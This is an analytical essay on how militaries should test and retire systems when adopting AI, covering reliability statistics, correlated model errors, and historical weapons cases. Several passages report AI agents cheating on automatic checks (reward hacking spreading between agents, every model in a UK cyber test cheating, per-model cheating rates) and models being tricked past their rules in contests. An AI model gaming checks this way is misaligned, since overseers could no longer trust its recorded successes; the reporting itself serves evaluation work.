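Suppose a program identifies vehicles correctly in 98 per cent of clear pictures and 60 per cent of smoky ones. If a tenth of the test pictures are smoky, it scores 94 per cent. If half the pictures in the war are smoky, it scores 79 per cent. Thousands more test pictures with the same mix would not reveal this drop, just as firing more Sparrow missiles at high, straight-flying drones would not have revealed how they would do against MiGs. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the ranking of AI agents can change with the choice of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge.

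A fault that affects 1 per cent of test cases may affect most cases in a war once the enemy knows how to trigger it, for example by making smoke on purpose. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to trick models into breaking their rules. In a contest in November 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the most resistant model failed in 0.3 per cent of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 230 attempts. An enemy would find it harder to make that many attempts on a classified network, but could test many camouflage patterns against a drone's camera.

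Trials of one model are often less independent than they look. Suppose testers give it 300 pictures, 30 from each of ten sites, and it labels all of them correctly. If these were independent trials, they would show 99 per cent reliability. But pictures of one site share buildings and light, so a model that gets one right will probably get the others right. If the correlation between results at the same site is 0.5, a standard correction divides 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5. The result is equivalent to about 19 independent trials, which would show only 85 per cent reliability.

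The same problem continues after the model enters service. A thousand copies of one model tend to make the same mistake on the same picture, while a thousand analysts make somewhat different ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's earlier finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave the group worse off than if its members relied on separate, less accurate judges.

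Buying a second model from another company helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. If two models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1 per cent of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, both will be wrong in nearly 8 per cent of cases. Some of the correlation in forecasting is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models.

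Agents that work in teams can also pass faults to one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated. The tasks were not military, but the results are a reason to test agents in the teams they will work in.

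Cheating also means that a recorded success may not be real. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, and all five cheated at times, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

### Thirty days and a new version

Under Hegseth's rule, the forces should be able to deploy a new model within 30 days of its release, which leaves time for some of this testing. A computer can run 299 recorded cases in an afternoon, but trials with troops are slower. If preparation takes one week and analysis another, a unit that runs two realistic missions a day can complete 32 in the remaining 16 days. If all of them succeed, the unit has shown 90 per cent reliability in one set of conditions. Showing the same in a desert, in a city, in snow and under jamming would take 116 missions, 29 in each, or 58 days.

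The next model may arrive soon afterwards, and the old one's test results may not apply to it. Kane and Chaudhry call the traditional approach of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete for models that change constantly. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) provides an example, comparing two versions of Meta's Llama, both with 70 billion parameters, on short factual questions.

| Response | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.3 |
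|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 40% |
| Wrong | 18% | 40% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 20% |

The newer version gave more correct answers, but more than twice as many wrong ones. Analysts who look elsewhere whenever the software declines to answer might have been better off with the older version.

### How much reliability varies by task and model

A single reliability figure is of little use, even for one model. Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, which was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. The figure for summarising comes from a separate leaderboard they cite.

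| Task | How often GPT-4o was wrong |
|---|---|
| Summarise a news article | 1.5% |
| Describe an invented business, event or product | Treated 19% as real |
| Write a longer answer about a topic on Wikipedia | 29% of claims unsupported |
| Answer a short factual question | 45% of the answers it gave |
| Describe an invented species or medicine | Treated 66% as real |

Current models may do much better, but the difference in performance between tasks matters for deciding what to retire. GPT-4o did well at the kind of work an officer needs when he gives a model a report to summarise, and badly at the kind he needs when he asks it to answer from memory about an obscure enemy unit. Results also varied widely between models. Kane and Chaudhry attribute error rates of up to 85 per cent on short questions to "frontier" models, but that figure came from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

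Models released in late 2026 also differ greatly from one another. Gray Swan measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Even two versions of Google's Gemini 4 differed: Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. The Pentagon has authorised eight suppliers, so it cannot assume that a good result for one model applies to its replacement.

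Average scores can hide differences that matter to troops. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that two years of progress in accuracy had brought only small improvements in reliability. It measures consistency separately from accuracy. One program might always fail on the same fifth of its tasks, while another fails on a random fifth of its attempts. Both score 80 per cent, but a service could keep the old procedure for the tasks the first program always fails, whereas with the second it would not know when to use the old procedure. The paper also keeps safety out of its overall score, because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent.

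If a model often cheats or makes things up on simple tasks in civilian tests, that is a good reason to investigate it before using it for targeting, though the military version may have better data and tighter controls. A low rate of such failures is much weaker evidence that the model is ready, because the tests had no enemy jamming its data or hiding from its sensors, and no troops waiting under fire for its answer. Civilian tests can therefore help a service decide which models to try first, but not when to retire an old system.

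### The retirement decision

Suppose an old system can be relied on to do 80 per cent of a task. The new one does all of it if it works and 20 per cent if it fails. If p is the probability that it works, its expected performance is 100p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 80p. That is more than 80 only if p is above 75 per cent. The general formula for the threshold is:

(old system − new system when it fails) / (new system when it works − new system when it fails)

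The table shows how the threshold changes with the circumstances. The last column gives the number of consecutive successes needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new system is above the threshold.

| Circumstances | Old | New, works | New, fails | Threshold | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 80 | 100 | 20 | 75% | 11 |
| Retirement saves money worth 10 points elsewhere | 80 | 110 | 30 | 62.5% | 7 |
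| A free reserve limits the damage of failure | 80 | 100 | 60 | 50% | 5 |
| The same reserve costs 4 points | 80 | 96 | 56 | 60% | 6 |
| Failure kills friendly troops | 80 | 100 | −100 | 90% | 29 |
| The enemy has learned to defeat the old system | 40 | 100 | 20 | 25% | 3 |

Advocates of fast adoption often have the last row in mind, where the old system has become so bad that little evidence is needed for the new one. But they need evidence that the old system is that bad. Systems that can kill the wrong people belong in the row above, where even 29 successes may be too few because a failure could be much worse than −100.

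A service that has not tested its new system could start with the success rate of earlier ones. DOT&E judged 89 of 167 systems effective, or 53 per cent. If the new system in the basic example had the same chance of being effective, it would be expected to do about 63 per cent of the task, so retiring the old one would be a mistake. But many systems that fall short still partly work. If a failed system still did 60 per cent of the task, the new system would be expected to do 81 per cent, about the same as keeping the old one.

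The calculation uses averages, which can mislead when copies of a system fail together. A 75 per cent chance of working could mean that the system fails on one mission in four, or that there is a one-in-four chance it fails throughout the war because the enemy has found a way to fool it. The expected performance is the same in both cases, but commanders can recover more easily from scattered failures than from losing the capability everywhere at once. A service should therefore require more than the threshold before it replaces a whole force with copies of one model.

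### Safeguards and what they cost

Running the old and new systems side by side gives the best comparison, because both face the same cases. For example, analysts and a model might label the same 200 pictures and disagree on 20. If the model is right on 15 of those 20, two equally good methods would produce a result at least this favourable to the model only about 2 per cent of the time. The analysts have to label the pictures before they see the model's answers, or automation bias may lead them to copy it. Someone also has to find out what was in the pictures. The main drawback is that the service has to pay for and staff both systems.

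Staged retirement limits the harm from a bad decision. If a service replaces a quarter of its units first and the new system fails, overall performance in the basic example falls from 80 to 65 instead of to 20. The service also learns how the new system performs before it replaces the rest. But staged retirement saves little money at first, because the old system's training school and supply chain have to stay open for the remaining units. For a while, commanders also have to coordinate units with different equipment.

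Storing the old equipment is cheaper than operating it, but stored equipment is useful only if people can still operate it. Crews need regular practice, and mechanics need spare parts that factories may have stopped making. Staff who use software for a procedure would likewise need to work without it now and then. Doing so one day in every 20 would take 5 per cent of their time on that task.

A working reserve also reduces the testing a service needs. *Bayesian zero-failure reliability demonstration*, a thesis from Durham University, studies how installing spare components can reduce the number of tests engineers need. Suppose a service wants a 99 per cent chance that at least one of two systems works. If the old one works 90 per cent of the time, the new one also needs to work only 90 per cent of the time, because both would then fail together in 1 per cent of cases. Testers would need 29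 successes in a row rather than 299. This works only if the two systems fail independently and troops can switch in time. An old system of a different kind is more likely than a second AI model to fail independently of the new one.

An independent body should run the decisive tests, because the developer and the service that wants the system both gain from a good result. Independent testers need their own experts and access to the raw data, which costs money and slows the programme somewhat. DOT&E could do this work, but Hegseth's cuts have left it with about half its former staff.

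### When waiting costs more than it saves

The strongest argument against so much testing is that soldiers may need a useful system while it is still being tested. Steckler also fears delay, but thinks deeply cutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers' lives.

We can use the basic example to estimate when a test is worth the delay. Suppose the test reliably shows whether the new system works, and the service cannot bring the old one back after retiring it. If the service tests first, it stays at the old system's 80 per cent until the test ends, then uses whichever system is better. Retiring the old system at once gives better expected performance only if the service is already very sure of the new one.

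| Useful life of the new system | Length of test | How sure the service must be to skip the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | One year | 97% |
| Two years | One year | 86% |
| Two years | One month | 99% |

The second row supports officials' objection to long tests of software that soon goes out of date. Shortening the test to a month removes most of the advantage of skipping it.

Continuous testing can make such short tests possible. Gray Swan runs its benchmarks on each new release and keeps the questions private so they stay out of training data. Bang and colleagues instead generate new questions for each test, and scores on their short factual questions varied by only about one percentage point between runs. A military test team could use either method to screen a new model within days, then spend its limited time with troops on whatever had changed. Steckler wants the Pentagon to invest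 in test environments and teams that attack its own systems, and to set clear minimum requirements.

Testing can also continue after the new system enters service. If a model labels 1,000 objects a month, analysts could label 50 of them independently. If an update raised the model's error rate from 5 to 20 per cent, they would find about ten errors in the next sample instead of two or three. The analysts would also stay in practice in case they had to take the work back.

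## What the cases share and whether AI is different

The table compares the cases using the four questions from the opening section. The last two columns also show whether the force removed the old system and whether it could bring that system back.

| Case | Promise | Given up | Evidence at the decision | Outcome | Removed? | Could it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-4 missiles, 1957 | Kills before a dogfight starts | Gun, dogfight training | Tests against easy targets | Early Sparrow: 8 kills per 100 firings | Yes | Yes, after years |
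| Laser-guided bombs, 1968 | Accurate bombing | Nothing | Combat trials | Large gain, except in cloud | No | Not needed |
| Link 16 on F-15s, 1990s | Better awareness | Nothing | 12,000-sortie comparison | 2.6 times as many kills per loss | No | Not needed |
| Network-centric warfare, to 2003 | Faster wins with smaller forces | Little | Theory, a few trials | Quick victory, poorly informed front line | No | Not needed |
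| Patriot automation, to 2003 | Faster interception | Operators' skill and judgement | Disputed results from 1991, tests that showed errors | Nine missiles engaged, three allied airmen killed | Partly | Only slowly |
| Stryker, 2000 | A medium-weight force soon | Some upgrades to older vehicles | A design already in production | In Iraq within three years | No | Not needed |
| Future Combat Systems, 2003 | A brigade anywhere in 96 hours | Armour, on paper | Wargames, mostly immature technology | Cancelled in 2009 | No | Not needed |
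| Replicator, 2023 | Thousands of drones in two years | Nothing | Some designs unfinished | Hundreds on time | No | Not needed |
| Ukraine's drones | Firepower despite a shell shortage | Nothing | Combat use | Most Russian equipment losses, by one estimate | No | Not needed |
| Mine package, 2025 | Clearance from outside the minefield | Four minesweepers | Incomplete tests, some poor results | Over four months to clear the routes, package's role unknown | Yes, in the Gulf | Partly, from Japan |
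| Army air cavalry, 2025 | Drones alongside fewer helicopters | Seven squadrons | Drones still in development | Too early to judge | Yes | Uncertain |
| Maven, 2026 | Faster targeting with fewer staff | Practice at manual work | Exercises, 60% accuracy in 2024 | 13,000 targets, accuracy unpublished | Partly | Not at the same pace |
| New Army network, 2026 | One shared picture | Older network sets | A large exercise with some failures | Too early to judge | Starting | If the Army stores the sets |

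Six of the thirteen forces removed an old system at least in part, but three of those cases are too recent or too secret to judge, so most of the evidence on early replacement comes from the F-4, Patriot and the minesweepers. F-4 crews lost chances to shoot down MiGs, Patriot batteries killed allied airmen, and the Navy may have lost time in the Strait of Hormuz. Future Combat Systems and Replicator also delivered far less than promised, but the services had kept their older equipment, so they lost mainly money and years.

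### Why the failures happened

Five mechanisms recur. Future Combat Systems shows four of them, and no case clearly shows all five.

| Mechanism | Cases that show it | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders took wargames or easy tests as proof | Future Combat Systems, F-4 | Patriot, whose operational tests had exposed the fault |
| Everything depended on one unproven part | F-4 (missiles), Future Combat Systems (network), mine package (unmanned craft), Replicator (control software) | Guided bombs, Link 16, Stryker |
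| Leaders set the schedule before the technology was ready | Future Combat Systems, Replicator | F-4, Patriot |
| Warnings had no effect | F-4, Patriot, Future Combat Systems, mine package | New Army network, whose security memo led to changes |
| Enemies avoided the system's strengths | F-4, network-centric warfare, Ukraine's drones | Patriot, which failed without any enemy action |

The clearest difference between the failures and the successes is that the failures depended on one unproven part. A guided bomb with a broken sensor still worked as an unguided bomb, but a thinly armoured vehicle was vulnerable without its network. The Army even made Future Combat Systems depend on WIN-T, a mobile network programme with the same weakness. According to Nextgov, the Pentagon approved WIN-T's development when only three of the twelve technologies it needed were ready.

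Haste explains less, since the F-4 and Patriot went wrong without a rushed schedule, while the Army bought the Stryker quickly and successfully. More recently, SpektreWorks, the small manufacturer of the LUCAS attack drone, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and American forces were using the drone in combat less than a year later, Steckler reports. The company had copied Iran's Shahed drone, which had already worked in war. A short schedule seems to do the most damage when engineers still have to invent something.

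Often the people with the power to act received warnings and disagreed with them. General Momyer knew that a colleague wanted a gun in the F-4, but he disagreed. Army leaders had GAO's advice before they began full development of Future Combat Systems, and RAND found that the Army sometimes interpreted expert doubts about its core requirements liberally. In other cases, information was lost at lower levels. Nobody taught Patriot crews about a fault that testers had found, and in 2026 the military missed an analyst's note that the site in Minab was a school. Better reporting could fix the second problem, but it would not have changed Momyer's mind.

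A new weapon can remain useful after an enemy adapts to it if its users can adapt in turn. When Russia jammed Ukraine's drones, Ukraine responded by controlling drones through fibre-optic cables. F-4 crews had no comparable solution for close-range combat until their aircraft were fitted with a gun.

### What the successes had in common

Guidance kits, the Link 16 data link and Ukraine's drones all gave something new to a force that could still fight without it. The Stryker and LUCAS were complete new systems, but their makers started from designs that already worked. Keeping the old equipment also made comparison easier. For example, the Air Force could fly F-15s with and without Link 16.

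A new system can fail even when it is added to old equipment instead of replacing it. The network kits that infantry tried in 2009 and 2010 were additions, and they did not help the troops carry out their missions. But because the kits were additions, the soldiers could go back to their old radios. Additions may also succeed more often because they are simpler projects. Fitting fins to a bomb, for example, is much easier than designing a brigade.

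The political scientist Kendrick Kuo contrasts how British and German forces used tanks in North Africa in 1941 and 1942, an older case that War Room (2026) also discusses. Between the wars, the British had built armoured brigades almost entirely from tanks and expected them to fight with little help from infantry or artillery. The Germans had added tanks to a system that still included both, and they fought better. The armies also differed in command, training and other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the older arms. But both had innovated, so it is hard to blame the British failure on resistance to change.

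Kuo (2022) concludes that the capabilities a force loses through innovation may matter as much as those it gains. He expects harmful innovation when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink, because it then gambles on something new and cuts older capabilities to pay for it. Those conditions fit the Army of 2000 better than the Pentagon of 2026, for which President Trump has requested $1.5 trillion in fiscal year 2027, about 50 percent more than the year before.

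### How far to trust the pattern

These cases are not a random sample. Disasters lead to inquiries, which produce the documents later writers use, while few people investigate equipment that worked. People also remember sceptics more easily when they were right. Grossman points out in *Book Review* that new weapons have had naysayers since the machine gun.

Academic research has tended to do the opposite and study successes. The political scientist Stephen Rosen wrote in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that an extensive search had found no clear-cut case of bad innovation in the American military. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023), in *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II*, argue that studying only successes keeps officers from seeing the failures, which they believe are more numerous. Neither approach counts every attempt, so neither can be used to calculate a failure rate.

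Twelve of the thirteen cases in the table are American, and some are closely related. Future Combat Systems and the Littoral Combat Ship came from the same theory in the same years, so one mistaken idea may be counted as two failures. The causes are also hard to separate. Future Combat Systems combined immature technology, a halved schedule and a poor forecast of the enemy, and it might have failed even if the Army had corrected any one of them.

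GAO's data on cost growth are more systematic, because its auditors collected similar information on dozens of programmes. David Walker told Congress that costs grew by 35 per cent in programmes with immature technology and 5 per cent in those with mature technology, which matches GAO's 2006 assessment of 52 programmes. A year later GAO reported a similar gap, 32.3 per cent against 2.6 per cent.

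The second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the same programmes were probably in both years' figures. The mature group was also small. In 2007 only 16 per cent of programmes had fully mature technologies at the start of development, which would be eight in a group of 50. Costs also rise for reasons other than immature technology. In another annual assessment, GAO found that 60 per cent of the $484 billion in cost growth had come after programmes entered production, though earlier faults may have caused some of that growth.

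Immature technologies do not seem to mature with time alone. GAO reported in July 2026 that nine programmes that had joined the Pentagon's faster acquisition route since 2018 with several immature technologies had made limited progress in maturing them.

These figures all concern cost and readiness. No comparable data appear to exist on what happens when a service retires an old system early. The case against early retirement therefore has narrower support than the case against starting with immature technology, since it rests on a few histories and the arithmetic of losing a fallback.

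### Reasons to expect AI to do better

The Army designed vehicles around radios that did not yet exist, whereas AI models are already in wide civilian use, so companies and their customers find many faults before the Pentagon buys anything. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) contrasts AI with laser-guided bombs and early naval networks, which were technically usable long before the services used them widely. The bombs were delayed partly by the long halt in the bombing of North Vietnam, a simpler cause, but her point still counters the idea that services always adopt technology too soon.

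Engineers can also correct software much faster than hardware. Getting a repaired Sparrow back to a carrier took months, whereas a company can send corrected code to every user within a day. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* notes that Ukrainian volunteers have fielded useful military AI software in weeks. Quick correction helps only if someone notices the fault and the service acts on it. The Army, for example, fielded new versions of Patriot's software that still misclassified aircraft.

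The strongest reason to think AI is different is the pace of progress, which two civilian tests illustrate. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the same setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, as ARC Prize confirmed.

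The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

No weapon in the earlier cases improved like this. Even the "dogfight" Sparrow, introduced years after the early models, still failed in most firings. If engineers had needed only eight months to make the missiles reliable, leaving out the gun would have done much less harm. Maven may have changed completely since 2024, so its accuracy then may be a poor guide to military AI today.

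But fast progress also means that a service loses less by waiting. If a model that is nearly good enough today will be clearly better in a year, a service that keeps the old procedure until then gives up only one year of the model's benefits. With a missile that needed 15 years of work, a service that waited would have given up far more.

The scores leave doubt about how well AI would perform in any particular military use. Even Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on nearly six in ten freelance projects. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed by about 30 points depending on the setup, so a model may perform quite differently inside the Pentagon's software. Neither test includes an enemy trying to make the model fail.

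### Reasons to expect AI to do worse

Commercial success may not carry over to combat. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, observes that AI companies work under the rule of law, while war is anarchic and too rare to supply much training data. A shop's software can learn from millions of sales a day, but there are few recent naval battles to learn from. Hardware is also a limit, because a cheap drone can only carry a small computer. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions.

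AI failures are also harder to predict and explain. Captain Ault's team could divide a Sparrow shot into steps and find the weak ones, but engineers can seldom do the same with a language model's wrong answer. A June 2025 CSIS report, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), finds that the Pentagon does not appear to be developing the tools to systematically assess the accuracy of its AI, let alone predict it. Better tools could narrow this gap, so it partly reflects a choice about what to develop.

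The range of uses makes prediction harder still. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, warns that the forces are putting modern AI into many more settings than they did the bounded autonomous systems of the past. Kane and Chaudhry compare it with Patriot, which had one narrow job and decades of testing but still shot down friendly aircraft. The same language model may summarise supply reports and rank targets on the same day. The range also helps, because staff can begin with the harmless tasks and learn where the model fails.

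Frequent updates cut both ways, since each one can remove a known fault and introduce a new one.

Human skill may be the hardest thing to restore. A company can store last year's AI model and switch back to it in minutes if an update goes wrong. The Air Force could put a gun in the F-4 because it had already developed a suitable cannon. But if a headquarters stops searching images by hand and its analysts move to other jobs, it can't recover their judgement from drawings or stored files. By Steckler's account, the Pentagon lost about 8 per cent of its civilian workforce in 2025, so it has already lost some of the people who could train replacements.

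### The cost of adopting too late

Forces can also lose by keeping old methods. France experimented with radar between the world wars but never built an equivalent of Chain Home, the British system that linked radar stations to air defence. Jensen and colleagues blame scattered projects and old ideas about war. They fear that the American services will likewise use AI only to perfect the tactics they already prefer. But France's problem was mainly that it never finished the new system, so it isn't clear that retiring an old one early would have helped.

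In the United States, Congress often keeps old equipment in service. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on a drone better able to operate under heavy jamming. Steckler reports that the appropriations committees repeatedly refused because they were not satisfied with the Air Force's plans for a replacement. The refusals may have prevented a gap in surveillance, or they may have prolonged one that would appear in a war with heavy jamming, and it is hard to tell which until such a war comes.

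Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, makes the most direct argument for replacing people. In July 2026 he said that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, the military should "let the AI do it", but added that "you got to be confident of that" (Military Times, *Let the AI do it*, 2026). AI does not get tired or frightened, and Kendall expects it to become perfect at telling which pop-up targets a rifleman on a range should shoot.

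Kendall also described a flight in an F-16 that AI was flying against an experienced pilot. Whenever the aircraft descended to 10,000 feet, the exercise's minimum altitude, the AI climbed and immediately resumed the manoeuvre. He judged it at least as good as the best pilots at this. The flight is good evidence of how AI performs a task with clear rules, but much weaker evidence of how well it can judge whether a man digging beside a road is planting a bomb.

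Kendall's standard is stricter than his slogan suggests, because he wants the machine to start out better than a person at their best. Suppose a rested soldier makes the right decision 98 times in 100 and an exhausted one 90 times. A program that is right 95 times would fail Kendall's test, although it would do better than the exhausted soldier. A service that applied his rule would therefore keep people in some jobs longer than a comparison of average performance alone would justify.

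Kendall worries about delay as well. In an interview in March, six days into the Iran campaign, he said that the United States was in a race with China to build automated forces and he could not say it was winning (ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*). He complained that the services mostly attach unmanned systems to what they already have, and that the Army was not talking about drone brigades like Ukraine's. Much of the evidence above favours adding new systems to existing forces in this way. But Kendall warned that "going fast in the wrong direction" wastes time and money, and he wants careful analysis before the services choose what to buy.

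Research on how innovations spread supports part of Kendall's concern. War on the Rocks notes that all the main powers had tanks, aircraft and radios after the First World War, but only Germany developed blitzkrieg. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the speed of adoption depends on both money and an organisation's ability to change itself. Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, argues that states gain a lasting advantage by spreading a technology widely, even if others invented it. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* applies the same reasoning to the Air Force and treats integration as the real test.

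Broad adoption takes trained people, new procedures and a willingness to use the tools. A force can start on all of these before it retires any existing system, so the theory is a stronger argument for starting this work early than for retiring proven systems early.

A military that falls behind can sometimes catch up. Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, describes catching up with rivals as central to military affairs for millennia. LUCAS shows how quickly a military can do this with a cheap drone, but copying a rival's trained staff and reorganised units would take much longer.

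### Facts and acceptable risk

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and trials or records could narrow them. Side-by-side trials can show whether a model or analysts are more accurate in smoke, and a week without the software would show how much skill a unit's staff have lost. The speed of adoption is also a factual question. CSIS's *Help Wanted* summarises the view of two Princeton computer scientists that AI is a "normal" technology that will spread over decades, as electricity did. If they are right, the forces have time to test replacements carefully. If AI spreads much faster, each year of delay does more harm.

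Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose a program has a 95 per cent chance of reducing mistaken strikes from 10 per thousand to 6, and a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault that raises them to 60. On average, the rate would fall to 8.7 per thousand. One commander might accept the program because it is expected to save lives. Another might refuse it because nobody could quickly restore the old procedure if the fault appeared. More testing could change the 5 per cent estimate, but commanders would still have to judge how much weight to give the worst case.

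Who bears the risk also matters. Slow adoption may mostly endanger soldiers who lack a useful tool, while rushing a targeting system into use may mostly endanger civilians who had no part in the choice. Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. That is partly a claim about which danger is larger, which evidence could test, and partly a judgment about whose danger should count for more.
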